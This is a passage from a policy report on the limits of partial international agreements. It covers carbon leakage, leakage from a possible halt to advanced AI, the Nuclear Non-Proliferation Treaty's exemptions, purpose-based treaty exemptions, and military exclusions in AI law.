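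The effect on trade is small partly because the rules were lenient. In the early years of the European scheme, governments gave vulnerable industries most of their permits free, so those industries had little reason to move. A stricter agreement might cause more leakage. Leakage also seems to depend on how easily the activity can move across the border. Some of the firmest evidence comes from electricity in the United States, where power companies under a regional carbon cap can buy from plants in the next state. One model that Chen and colleagues cite estimates a leakage rate of 45 percent for California's scheme.

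The 2012 Kyoto study's finding of total offset looks like the exception. Based on the other evidence, partial climate agreements probably keep most of the reductions they achieve. How much they keep also depends heavily on which states take part. In another model that Chen and colleagues describe, leakage through lost competitiveness falls from 28 percent to 3 percent if China joins the European Union's effort.

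### Leakage from an AI agreement

No international agreement yet halts the development of advanced AI, so leakage from one can only be forecast. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, the group behind the draft superintelligence agreement by Scher and colleagues, has frankly described how outside states could undermine it. The team still wants governments to adopt the agreement and argues that it could withstand these pressures.

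Relocating AI training would be easier than relocating heavy industry. A company barred from carrying out a large training run at home could use a data centre in an outside state, and its engineers could operate the chips over the internet. A developer in an outside state can also rent chips inside a member state unless somebody checks how customers use them. The team adds that a member government might secretly move research to an unmonitored country, and that even the possibility would erode trust among the members.

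Researchers can also move to states outside the agreement. Few people can advance the most capable AI systems, so a few departures could give an outside programme a disproportionate boost. An agreement that banned their work at home would also give some of them a reason to leave.

If members stopped buying chips for large training runs, demand would fall and chips would become cheaper for outside states, as oil does when some countries agree to burn less of it. States that control the chip supply could refuse to sell, an option that countries trying to burn less oil do not have, although smuggling would make the refusal less effective. Even without many chips, outside states could work on better hardware and algorithms to reduce the amount of computing they needed. The MIRI team thinks a state with little computing power would take many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage this way.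 That judgement about the pace of research is one of the assumptions on which the whole plan depends.

Firms in outside states, free of safety rules and monitoring costs, could undercut firms in member states. The team expects the disadvantaged firms to lobby their governments against joining. Firms in outside states would lobby too, because they would collect the profits of a successful superintelligence but would not have to pay damages for a disaster that killed everyone. Lost market share could therefore shrink the coalition as well as shift some activity abroad.

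A leakage rate would be a poor guide to the harm done when AI research moves outside an agreement. When 27 percent of an emission cut leaks, 73 percent of the benefit remains. But if a small fraction of the world's AI research moved, it might do no harm, or it might push one reckless project over the threshold. The MIRI team warns that under partial adoption, the most careful developers slow down while the reckless ones race ahead. This matches the case in the earlier arithmetic where each of the five outsiders carries a 5 percent risk instead of 1 percent.

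How much that matters depends on how likely superintelligence would be to cause a catastrophe once built, which is disputed. The MIRI team believes that superintelligence built with present methods would lead to human extinction. On that view, an agreement that failed to stop outside projects could only delay the disaster. Someone who thought each project had a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe would see value in reducing the number of projects from ten to two, since that would lower the total risk from about 65 to 19 percent.

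### When the leader stops

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The MIRI team likewise expects the country in second place to catch up with a paused leader and then carry on as before.

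The second half of that prediction is less certain than the first. A developer that is behind can read the leader's papers, study any models the leader releases, and train its own systems on their outputs. It also avoids some expensive failures by learning which approaches work. Once it catches up, it loses these advantages and has to find each improvement itself, so its progress could slow. How much it slows depends on how much of a follower's progress comes from the leader, which models of technological diffusion are designed to estimate.

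A pause might also calm followers who race mainly out of fear, as in the assurance game, or tempt followers to try to take the lead, as in the case Roussel and colleagues call Subversion.

If the slowing effect is real, it is a form of negative leakage and should be strongest when every leading developer stops at once. If only the United States paused, smaller developers could keep learning from China's laboratories, whereas a pause by both countries would leave them with only the methods and models already in circulation.

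## Exemptions for named states: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) exempted the five existing nuclear powers and restrained its other parties. A halt to advanced AI would do the reverse, requiring the leading states to stop while others might carry on. The idea for the treaty goes back to a 1961 United Nations resolution sponsored by Ireland. Most observers then expected the number of nuclear-armed states to rise sharply, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT*. The treaty came into force in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

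### The bargain, article by article

Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. It names no country, but only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China met the condition, and no other country ever can. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean giving up its arsenal. The parties could amend the date, but an amendment needs the approval of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states, so each of the five can veto any change to its own exemption.

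In Article I, reprinted in IAEA Bulletin's *Text of the NPT* (1985), the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons "to any recipient whatsoever" or to help non-nuclear states make them. In Article II, the non-nuclear states promise not to make or acquire such weapons. Neither article limits how many weapons the five may build or how much they may improve them.

Article III requires non-nuclear-weapon states that join the treaty to accept *safeguards*, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states do not have to accept them. Article III also forbids parties to export nuclear material or specialised equipment to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply to the material involved. The cut-off date makes India a non-nuclear-weapon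 state in law, so this rule covers parties' sales to India even though it never joined.

In return, Article IV recognises every party's right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits the parties to share it. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament, but it sets no deadline and no limit on the number of warheads.

An exempt state gives up very little under Article I, because few governments want to give away their most powerful weapons, and it benefits from Article II, which keeps new competitors from appearing. A non-nuclear state gives up much more. But if it would want a bomb mainly because a neighbour might build one, it is in an assurance game and would prefer that both abstain. Inspections constrain such a state but also help it, because they provide some evidence about the neighbour.

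### Nine nuclear-armed states

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that ten states might have nuclear weapons by 1970, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. As of 2026, nine states have them.

| State | First test | Position under the treaty | Warheads, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | Exempt | 5,177 |
| Russia | 1949 (Soviet Union) | Exempt | 5,459 |
| Britain | 1952 | Exempt | 225 |
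| France | 1960 | Exempt, joined in 1992 | 290 |
| China | 1964 | Exempt, joined in 1992 | 600 |
| India | 1974 | Never joined | 180 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Never joined | 170 |
| Israel | None confirmed | Never joined | 90 |
| North Korea | 2006 | Announced its withdrawal in 2003 | 50 |

The warhead figures are estimates by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, whose total of 12,241 appears in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The treaty may have limited the number of governments that could start a nuclear war, but the five states it exempts still hold about 96 percent of those warheads.

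More than 30 states have explored building nuclear weapons. South Africa built a small arsenal, dismantled it and joined the treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory and joined a few years later. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that no state has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards.

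Kennedy's forecast is a weak baseline for judging the treaty, however. It was a warning, and it may have overstated how far nuclear weapons would have spread without the treaty. Some of the restraint also came before the treaty. Sweden, for instance, was already winding down its weapons research when it signed. Israel had probably assembled its first weapons by 1967, before the treaty opened for signature, so its arsenal is not evidence that the treaty failed to restrain a member.

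The states outside the treaty have caused problems beyond their own arsenals. A.Q. Khan, who led Pakistan's enrichment work, ran a network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan had never accepted Article II or the treaty's export rule, so the sales did not breach any duty it owed under the NPT. Israel's absence caused diplomatic damage. When the parties made the treaty permanent in 1995, they also adopted a resolution, important to the Arab states, that called for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Israel stayed outside the treaty, no such zone was created, and the dispute caused the treaty's 2015 review conference to fail.

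### India, its suppliers and the 2008 waiver

The plutonium in India's 1974 nuclear device came from a reactor that Canada had supplied after India promised to use it peacefully. Canada suspended its nuclear trade with India, and in 1975 seven supplier states began to coordinate their export rules. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which decides by consensus and operates without a treaty. Under its early guidelines, members sold listed items only if the buyer accepted inspections of those items, so a buyer could still run an uninspected weapons programme elsewhere. In 1992 the group closed this gap by requiring *full-scope safeguards*, meaning inspection of all the buyer's nuclear activities. India refused and lost access to almost all foreign reactors and fuel.

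The embargo did not stop India's weapons programme. India announced five more nuclear tests in May 1998, and Pakistan carried out its own later that month. The United States imposed sanctions on both countries but had waived nearly all of them by the end of the year.

India was also short of uranium, and its power reactors were running well below capacity. In 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to reopen civil nuclear trade. India promised to separate its civil plants from its military ones, open the civil ones to inspection, maintain its voluntary moratorium on testing and support talks on a treaty to ban further production of material for bombs. It did not have to join the NPT or limit its arsenal.

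Every member of the NSG had to consent to the deal. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the members that resisted, and they wanted trade to end if India tested again. On 6 September 2008 the group exempted India from the full-scope rule, and the final text provided only for consultations if a problem arose. India put 14 of its 22 reactors under safeguards, kept the other eight outside, and began importing uranium.

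Critics had warned that foreign fuel for power stations would free India's own uranium for weapons. India's arsenal has grown from an estimated 60 to 70 warheads in 2008 to about 180. But Pakistan's grew from about 60 to 170 over the same period without a waiver, so India's increase alone is poor evidence that the waiver was responsible. Pakistan is an imperfect comparison, though, because it may have built more weapons in reaction to India's new access to fuel.

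Pakistan asked for similar terms and the United States refused. India had promised to support the treaty to end production of bomb material, but from 2009 Pakistan blocked negotiations on it, citing the Indian waiver among its reasons.

China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in 2004 and later agreed to build more reactors in Pakistan, which had no waiver. China argued that an earlier agreement covered these sales. The United States disputed this, but the group has no court or penalties, so the construction went ahead. China has also opposed India's admission to the NSG, arguing that members should be parties to the NPT.

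The waiver gave India much of the access to civilian nuclear technology that Article IV offers, without the promise not to acquire nuclear weapons that other states made in Article II. No party left the treaty in response. The clearest damage was to the suppliers' common rule, which became harder to defend after the strongest suppliers made an exception for a friendly state.

### How much restraint the treaty caused

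Non-nuclear states mostly keep their promise, but many of them may never have wanted a bomb. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews attempts to deal with this selection problem. Of 13 statistical studies of the link between the treaty and proliferation, six found less proliferation where the treaty applied, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

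CSIS judged *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Fuhrmann and Lupu, 2016) the most advanced of these attempts. Fuhrmann and Lupu treated each country in each year as a separate observation and estimated how likely that country was to have ratified the treaty. They then matched observations of members with very similar observations of non-members. In the matched sample, members had a 1.14 percent probability of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.65 percent for non-members. The treaty also appeared to reduce the chance that a state would succeed in building nuclear weapons.

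The matching works only if the researchers have measured whatever makes a government want a bomb, and governments have good reason to hide that. If seven in every 100 outside states secretly wanted nuclear weapons, but only one in 100 otherwise similar members did, the figures would show much the same gap even if the treaty had stopped nobody. Fuhrmann and Lupu tested how sensitive their result was to such hidden differences and found that only a large difference would reverse the direction of the result.

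Secrecy also makes the data uncertain. Historians disagree about when some weapons programmes began and ended. Because so few states have built a bomb, reclassifying a handful of cases can change a study's conclusion.

Comparing members with non-members could also underestimate the treaty's effect. If a non-member holds back because inspectors have reassured it about its neighbours, or is slowed by export controls, the two groups look more alike. On balance, the study is good evidence that membership reduces the pursuit of nuclear weapons, but it gives only a rough idea of how much.

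### Guarantees, pressure, lack of demand and collusion

Many states had no strong reason to build a bomb. Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Nuclear Politics*, a book on the strategic causes of proliferation, quote Brazil's navy minister of the early 1980s, Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." Brazil's navy was running a secret enrichment programme at the time, so the remark should be read with some caution. Still, if most governments thought this way, the treaty mostly formalised restraint they would have shown anyway.

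Some states that did face serious threats had an American promise of protection. Japan and West Germany could have built nuclear weapons but chose to rely on their alliances with the United States. In *Article Review Forum 68*, a debate introduced by Maddux (2017), the reviewer Hal Brands accepts that guarantees restrained allies but wonders how much of that restraint came from the American troops stationed in West Germany and South Korea rather than from the promise itself.

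The United States also used threats. South Korea began a weapons programme in the early 1970s, when it doubted that American troops would stay. Washington warned that the programme would put the alliance at risk, and pressed France to cancel the sale of a plant that could have extracted plutonium. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and gave up the programme soon afterwards. The alliance, the pressure and the treaty all discouraged the programme, so their separate effects are hard to measure through either historical research or statistical analysis.

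Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller, whose work Maddux summarises, found that when the United States could not stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from developing weapons, it urged them to keep quiet and avoid testing. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States wanted Pakistan's help and put the issue aside "for the time being", as Harold Brown, then defence secretary, explained.

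In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) combine several of these explanations in a game-theoretic model. They argue that the superpowers colluded, each helping to coerce states that would not comply, but that coercion was feasible only because most states complied voluntarily.

Suppose that 30 states could build a bomb, that stopping each one would take the superpowers 5 units of effort, and that preventing proliferation is worth 60 units to them. Coercing all 30 would take 150 units, so they would not try. If 25 comply on their own, coercing the other five takes only 25 units and is worth doing. Voluntary compliance also depends on coercion, because some of the 25 comply only if they expect the superpowers to stop their rivals.

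The superpowers also had to cooperate with each other, because if the United States had restrained its allies while the Soviet Union let its own arm, the Soviet side would have gained an advantage. Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers colluded because both had seen allies acquire nuclear weapons. France built a bomb and withdrew from NATO's military command, and China became the Soviet Union's rival. Collusion then kept the superpowers' allies from becoming more independent and prevented either superpower from exploiting the other's restraint.

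Coe and Vaynman test their predictions against the record of the treaty's negotiation and a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. They find support for the predictions and conclude that the regime reduced proliferation substantially. Nicholas Miller's later work focuses on American policy. In a debate published by H-Diplo/ISSF, Coe objects that it neglects the Soviet role.

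The historian Leopoldo Nuti, another of Maddux's reviewers, gives more weight to Soviet fears of a nuclear-armed West Germany and stresses the rough nuclear parity that forced the superpowers to stabilise Europe. He also says both superpowers set non-proliferation aside when it clashed with larger strategic aims, and Pakistan's case supports him on this. His argument weakens Coe and Vaynman's account of why the collusion began more than it weakens their claim that the collusion mattered.

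### The unmet promise to disarm

The main complaint against the exemption is that the five exempt states treat it as permanent. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that states must both pursue and conclude negotiations on nuclear disarmament. World stockpiles have fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, but most of the cuts came from the United States and Russia after the Cold War ended. New START, the last treaty limiting those two countries' arsenals, expired in February 2026, and China is expanding its arsenal.

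The treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which the parties had to decide whether to extend it. Non-nuclear states could therefore threaten to let it lapse if the five nuclear-weapon states did not disarm. They lost that option in 1995, when the parties extended the treaty indefinitely after an intense American diplomatic campaign.

The five nuclear-weapon states' failure to keep their commitment on disarmament has caused resentment and given other states a reason to resist stronger inspections. After inspectors failed to detect Iraq's weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA drew up an Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives them wider access. Brazil has declined to accept such further restrictions until the nuclear-weapon states make progress on disarmament.

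The exemption may also make the exempt states more dangerous to others. Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory, and Russia later invaded it. The German research institute SWP (2026) argues that Russia has used its nuclear arsenal to shield a conventional war of aggression by deterring Western states from deeper involvement. The war gives other states a reason not to renounce nuclear weapons, despite the NPT.

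Frustrated governments responded by negotiating the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017. It entered into force in January 2021 and has more than 70 parties. Its ban on possessing nuclear weapons exempts no state, so a nuclear-armed state may join only if it has destroyed its weapons or commits to doing so by a deadline. All nine nuclear-armed states have stayed out, as have most allies of the United States. Supporters hope the treaty will make nuclear weapons less acceptable over time, while opponents fear it will draw attention away from the NPT's inspections.

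That experience supports the main defence of the NPT's exemption. The United States and the Soviet Union would not have joined a treaty that disarmed them, and without them the treaty would have had few means of enforcement. The five exempt states are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council, where each can veto sanctions. The exemption gave them a reason to act against new nuclear-armed states, because it was a privilege they wanted to protect. But this argument justifies the exemption only to the extent that they enforce the treaty, and Pakistan and India both benefited when the United States had other priorities.

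### The 2026 review conference

Parties meet every five years to review the treaty and try to agree on a final document by consensus. The eleventh review conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Viet Nam, prepared four drafts but did not put the last one forward for adoption. The conferences of 2015 and 2022 had also failed, and Elbahtimy (2026) notes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that three in a row had never failed before.

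Iran's nuclear programme was the immediate obstacle to consensus at the 2026 review conference. The United States said it would have accepted the fourth draft and accused Iran of holding the other parties hostage. Iran replied that two nuclear-armed states, the United States and Israel, had attacked it and were now misusing the conference. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) attributes the collapse to references to Iran that the United States insisted on keeping. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that a single regional issue had also deadlocked each of the previous two conferences.

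Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five exempt states for refusing to talk seriously about disarmament. The drafts support this criticism. According to the United Nations account, negotiators weakened or removed language on the urgency of disarmament, the expansion of arsenals, a successor to New START, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. Even a successful conference would therefore have done little to end the exemption.

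Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that Viet called a third failure "disastrous" for the regime. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, stressed that the treaty's obligations remain in force. She also warned the five nuclear-weapon states that they are wrong to expect other states to keep renouncing nuclear weapons while they neglect their own duty to disarm.

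A missing final document is a poor measure of how well the treaty is working, because a few determined parties can block one. The 1980 and 2005 conferences also ended without one, and no wave of withdrawals followed them either. The next conference is due in 2031.

Rivalry among the exempt states may be the more serious danger. Bell and colleagues (2023) argue that the foundations of American non-proliferation policy are weakening and that Washington will have to offer more to reach deals with states that might build a bomb. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that competition between the United States, China and Russia is undermining the cooperation that sustained the regime. If Coe and Vaynman are right, a state that chose not to build a bomb because it expected the great powers to stop its rivals from building one would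 then have much less reason to keep to that choice.

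## Exemptions for a purpose or an activity

An agreement can bind all its parties equally and still exempt one use or activity, such as vaccine research or testing bombs underground. Some of these exemptions do little harm, while others let the banned activity continue under a different label. To tell them apart, it helps to ask whether inspectors can distinguish the exempt activity from the banned one, whether the exempt activity carries the same hazard, and whether anything limits its scale.

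The Chemical Weapons Convention does fairly well on all three. A party may make nerve agents such as sarin to test gas masks, but it may hold no more than one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals at any time. It must also declare the laboratories involved and let inspectors visit them. A tonne of sarin could still kill a great many people, but the limit is far below the thousands of tonnes that armies once stockpiled.

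A bad answer to one question can be tolerable if the answers to the others are good. For example, nobody needs to limit how much of an exempt activity a party does if the activity is harmless.

### Underground nuclear tests

By the late 1950s, fallout from open-air nuclear tests was reaching every country. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began talks on banning all tests in 1958, but they could not agree on how to check for underground tests, which are hard to distinguish from small earthquakes. By early 1963 the United States wanted at least seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. That August the three countries settled for the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere,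 in Outer Space*, the treaty allows underground explosions unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's territory.

This rule depends on where a bomb explodes and where its debris goes, so nobody has to judge the tester's intentions. Other states can also detect an open-air test from outside the country. The three governments stopped open-air tests but continued testing underground. The figures come from Fedchenko's yearly counts in *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017*, and include the two bombs dropped on Japan.

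| Nuclear explosions | 1945–1963 | 1964–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Soviet Union and Britain, above ground or under water | 457 | 0 |
| United States, Soviet Union and Britain, underground | 136 | 1,199 |
| France and China, above ground | 4 | 69 |
| All other underground explosions | 5 | 188 |
| Total | 602 | 1,456 |

The treaty appears to have greatly reduced fallout. The United Nations radiation committee, in *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* (2000), estimates that the world average annual dose from atmospheric tests peaked at 0.11 millisieverts in 1963, roughly a twentieth of the dose from natural sources, and was below 0.006 by the 1990s. France and China stayed outside the treaty and carried out all the later atmospheric tests, the last in 1980. Because fallout accumulates, their 69 explosions reduced the treaty's benefit, but they did not cancel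 it.

Some of the decline might have happened anyway. The United States was already moving its tests underground and conducted 57 there in 1962. But the three governments had tried an informal halt to testing from late 1958, and it collapsed in 1961. The Soviet Union then set off 136 explosions above ground or under water in two years. It therefore seems unlikely that all three would have avoided atmospheric tests for decades without a treaty.

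Underground tests still caused some contamination. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* notes that many of them vented radioactive material into the air, although the UN committee describes such releases as infrequent. Some debris crossed borders, which the treaty forbids. For example, monitors outside the Soviet Union detected debris from its 1965 Chagan explosion. Underground tests had much less explosive force in total than atmospheric ones, at 90 megatons compared with 440, according to La Radioactivité's *Testing Nuclear Weapons*.

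The treaty did much less to slow the arms race. The three parties averaged about 41 explosions a year from 1964 to 1992, up from 31 a year between 1945 and 1963. That increase does not show that the treaty encouraged testing, since both superpowers wanted more kinds of warhead anyway. But underground tests worked well for developing them, and the treaty did not limit the number of such tests. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to limit their size until the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which set a maximum of 150 kilotons per test.

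The parties said in the preamble that they sought to end all nuclear tests as well as radioactive contamination. NTI's *Partial Test Ban Treaty* records that the three governments resumed talks on a complete ban in 1977, and that the United States declined to continue them in 1982. States agreed a comprehensive ban in 1996, but it is still not in force because nine of the states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. The public had cared about testing mainly because of fallout, so the partial ban may have delayed the complete one by removing the most visible harm.

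### Peaceful nuclear explosions

India complied with the Partial Test Ban, which it had joined, by setting off its 1974 nuclear explosion underground. It also relied on a second exemption, for peaceful uses. Its 1956 agreement with Canada limited the reactor that made the plutonium to peaceful purposes but did not provide for inspections. India called the device a "peaceful nuclear explosive". Canada had warned in 1971 that it would not accept such a use, but the agreement did not expressly rule it out.

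The label sounds stranger now than it did then. The United States had set off 27 nuclear explosions to explore uses such as digging canals and releasing natural gas, and the Soviet Union eventually carried out more than 100. But a device that can dig a harbour can also be used as a weapon, so observers cannot tell from the explosion which use its maker intends. Raja Ramanna, who had led the Indian project, said in 1997 that the 1974 device had been a bomb.

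The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had closed this gap for its own members. Non-nuclear states that joined gave up all nuclear explosive devices, whatever their purpose. In exchange, the treaty promised them the benefits of peaceful explosions, though the nuclear powers would keep control of the devices. India had not joined, so neither the ban nor the promise applied to it.

As Fedchenko notes, the 1976 Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union defined the explosions it covered as those "for peaceful purposes", which could have led to disputes. In practice the treaty applied to any explosion away from the declared weapon test sites and set the same limit of 150 kilotons on each one, so a weapons designer had little to gain from calling a test peaceful. The comprehensive ban of 1996 prohibits every nuclear explosion, whatever its purpose.

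### Protective work on biological weapons

The main ban in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 includes an exemption based on purpose. Parties may not develop, produce or keep biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. Some exemption was unavoidable, because laboratories need live anthrax to test an anthrax vaccine, and a government that suspects an enemy of cheating will want to study the agents that enemy might use.

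The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositaries, the states that keep its official records. At about the same time, it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes presented as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. The wider weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on agents including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992, after a senior scientist defected and the Soviet Union collapsed.

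The exemption gave this work a cover story, but the convention's lack of routine verification was probably a bigger problem. Even honest defensive work can look suspicious to other states. In 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, without live germs, to learn how well it would spread them. American officials considered this defensive, but some arms control specialists thought it broke the convention, which bans weapons designed to deliver biological agents for hostile purposes.

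A limit like the one-tonne rule for chemicals would help less with bacteria because they multiply. A laboratory with one legal vial and a fermenter could grow a military stockpile in weeks. Inspectors would learn little from the amount in the freezer, so they would need to examine the site's equipment and what its staff are doing. Protective research can also cause an accidental outbreak, so it partly fails the hazard test.

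### Cruisers under the Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had a different weakness, because it did not limit the number of cruisers, which were smaller and faster than battleships. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to scrap many battleships, stop building new ones for ten years with a few exceptions, and limit the total battleship tonnage each navy could keep. They also limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but they could not agree on how many cruisers each navy should have.

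The five navies built more than 50 heavy cruisers over the next 15 years, most of them close to the permitted maximum. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to limit them, largely because Britain wanted many cruisers to protect its trade routes and the United States wanted fewer, larger ones. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 capped heavy cruisers at 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan.

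This resembles leakage, except that the activity grew among the parties instead of in outside states. The treaty did not cause all of it, since navies had wartime ships to replace and the United States had few modern cruisers in 1922. But the sudden popularity of 10,000-ton ships with eight-inch guns is harder to explain without the treaty, because most earlier cruisers had been much smaller. Naval designers were now building up to the treaty's limit on each ship.

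Foreign observers could easily tell a cruiser from a battleship, although Japan and Italy understated the tonnage of some ships. Cruisers were also cheaper and much less powerful, so a race to build them was less dangerous than the battleship race it replaced. The exemption failed mainly because it allowed too much building, and the parties could fix this for a time because ships are large and easy to count.

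### Submarine reactors and AUKUS

The standard nuclear safeguards agreement allows a non-nuclear state to withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military activity that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not ban. The main example is submarine propulsion, which interested some European governments when negotiators drafted the rules around 1970. No state has yet used this exemption.

The state must tell the IAEA about the activity and promise not to use the material for weapons. The two sides then agree on how long inspections will stop and what the state will report. The agency is entitled to know the total amount and composition of the uninspected material, but it cannot veto the military activity or demand classified details about it. Inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

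Canada considered nuclear submarines in the late 1980s but cancelled the plan. Australia would be the first state to use the exemption, under the AUKUS partnership it formed with the United States and Britain in 2021. It plans to buy American submarines from the early 2030s and later build its own. American and British submarine reactors run on weapons-grade uranium, and a single reactor contains enough for several bombs.

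Australia would find it difficult to divert that uranium. Its partners intend to supply the reactors as sealed units that need no refuelling, so Australia would have to cut one open and process the fuel chemically, and its partners would probably notice that a submarine was missing. Australia has also promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel.

The precedent is more worrying than the Australian case itself. A state with its own enrichment plant could withdraw uranium from safeguards for submarines that it never finishes, and the rules set no limit on the amount. Brazil enriches uranium, is developing a nuclear submarine and has been discussing special arrangements with the IAEA. Iranian officials have cited naval propulsion as a reason to enrich uranium to higher levels. China says AUKUS itself breaches the purpose of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the three partners deny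 this. How much the Australian arrangement weakens the rules will depend on whether later applicants have to accept equally strict terms.

### Do major powers give up only what they can replace?

Negotiators usually know that an exemption has drawbacks. They grant it because a government would otherwise refuse to sign or fail to win approval at home. In 1963 the American military chiefs supported the Partial Test Ban on condition that the United States kept up a vigorous underground testing programme. The treaty might not have passed the Senate without their support.

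In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. If they are right, a state that gives up something useful will usually insist on an exemption for whatever serves the same purpose.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Biological Weapons Convention as their leading example. Germs were an unreliable weapon because they could harm the attacker's own side, and the major powers already had nuclear weapons. British analysts said at the time that biological weapons would add almost nothing to nuclear deterrence. A ban also kept a cheap weapon of mass destruction away from poorer states. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the parties signed without inspections because they did not expect violations to seriously threaten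 their security.

They explain two other apparent counterexamples in the same way. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit, but few people then thought such weapons were militarily effective. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences that would not have changed the strategic balance, and the United States withdrew once the technology began to look viable. Both treaties mainly restricted deployment, which is easier to monitor than development and easier to reverse if a rival cheats.

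The Partial Test Ban fits the pattern closely, since underground testing was a direct substitute for open-air testing. So does the comprehensive ban, since after the United States stopped testing in 1992, it built up computer simulations and laboratory experiments to maintain its existing warheads. The safeguards exemption for submarine reactors also fits, because it kept a military option open for states that had given up nuclear weapons.

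The Washington treaty is the hardest case for the claim. Most admirals in 1922 still regarded the battleship as the decisive weapon at sea, and a cruiser could not fight one on equal terms. Yet the major naval powers scrapped battleships and stopped building more. Emery-Xu and colleagues could reply that the treaty limited numbers and left each power with a fleet, and that aircraft carriers and submarines were already emerging as alternatives. But they would then weaken the claim by conceding that rivals can cap their most powerful weapon when they agree on relative strength and can count each other's stocks.

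Another difficulty is that analysts judge a weapon's usefulness after states have given it up, and may infer from that decision that it was not very powerful. They can also find some substitute for almost any weapon. The Soviet Union already had thousands of nuclear warheads when it expanded its secret germ programme, so its leaders evidently saw some value in biological weapons. The argument is therefore best treated as a warning drawn from a small number of cases. The warning is serious for advanced AI, because no other technology could obviously replace a system that speeds up research, cyberattacks and military planning all at once.

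### Military exclusions in AI law

Existing AI rules contain broad exemptions for security. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by public or private organisations. If someone later uses such a system for policing or another civilian purpose, the Act applies. It also covers systems sold for both civilian and military use. A separate exemption covers AI developed solely for scientific research.

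The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, also from 2024, does not cover national defence. Parties need not apply its rules to activities that protect national security, but those activities must still respect international law, including human rights obligations. Parties may also exempt research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights or democracy.

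These exclusions have sensible legal reasons. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states, and governments were unlikely to let a law on product safety and fundamental rights govern their weapons. The exclusions also do limited damage when the harm comes from a particular use. If a bank's software unfairly refuses loans, for example, regulators can correct it without inspecting military systems.

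Such exemptions work much less well when the danger lies in the model itself. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that training determines a model's capabilities and that every system built on the model inherits them. Because one model serves many purposes, no single application reveals everything it can do. A military laboratory and a software company could train nearly identical models, and an inspector who examined their chips would learn little about which model was for military use.

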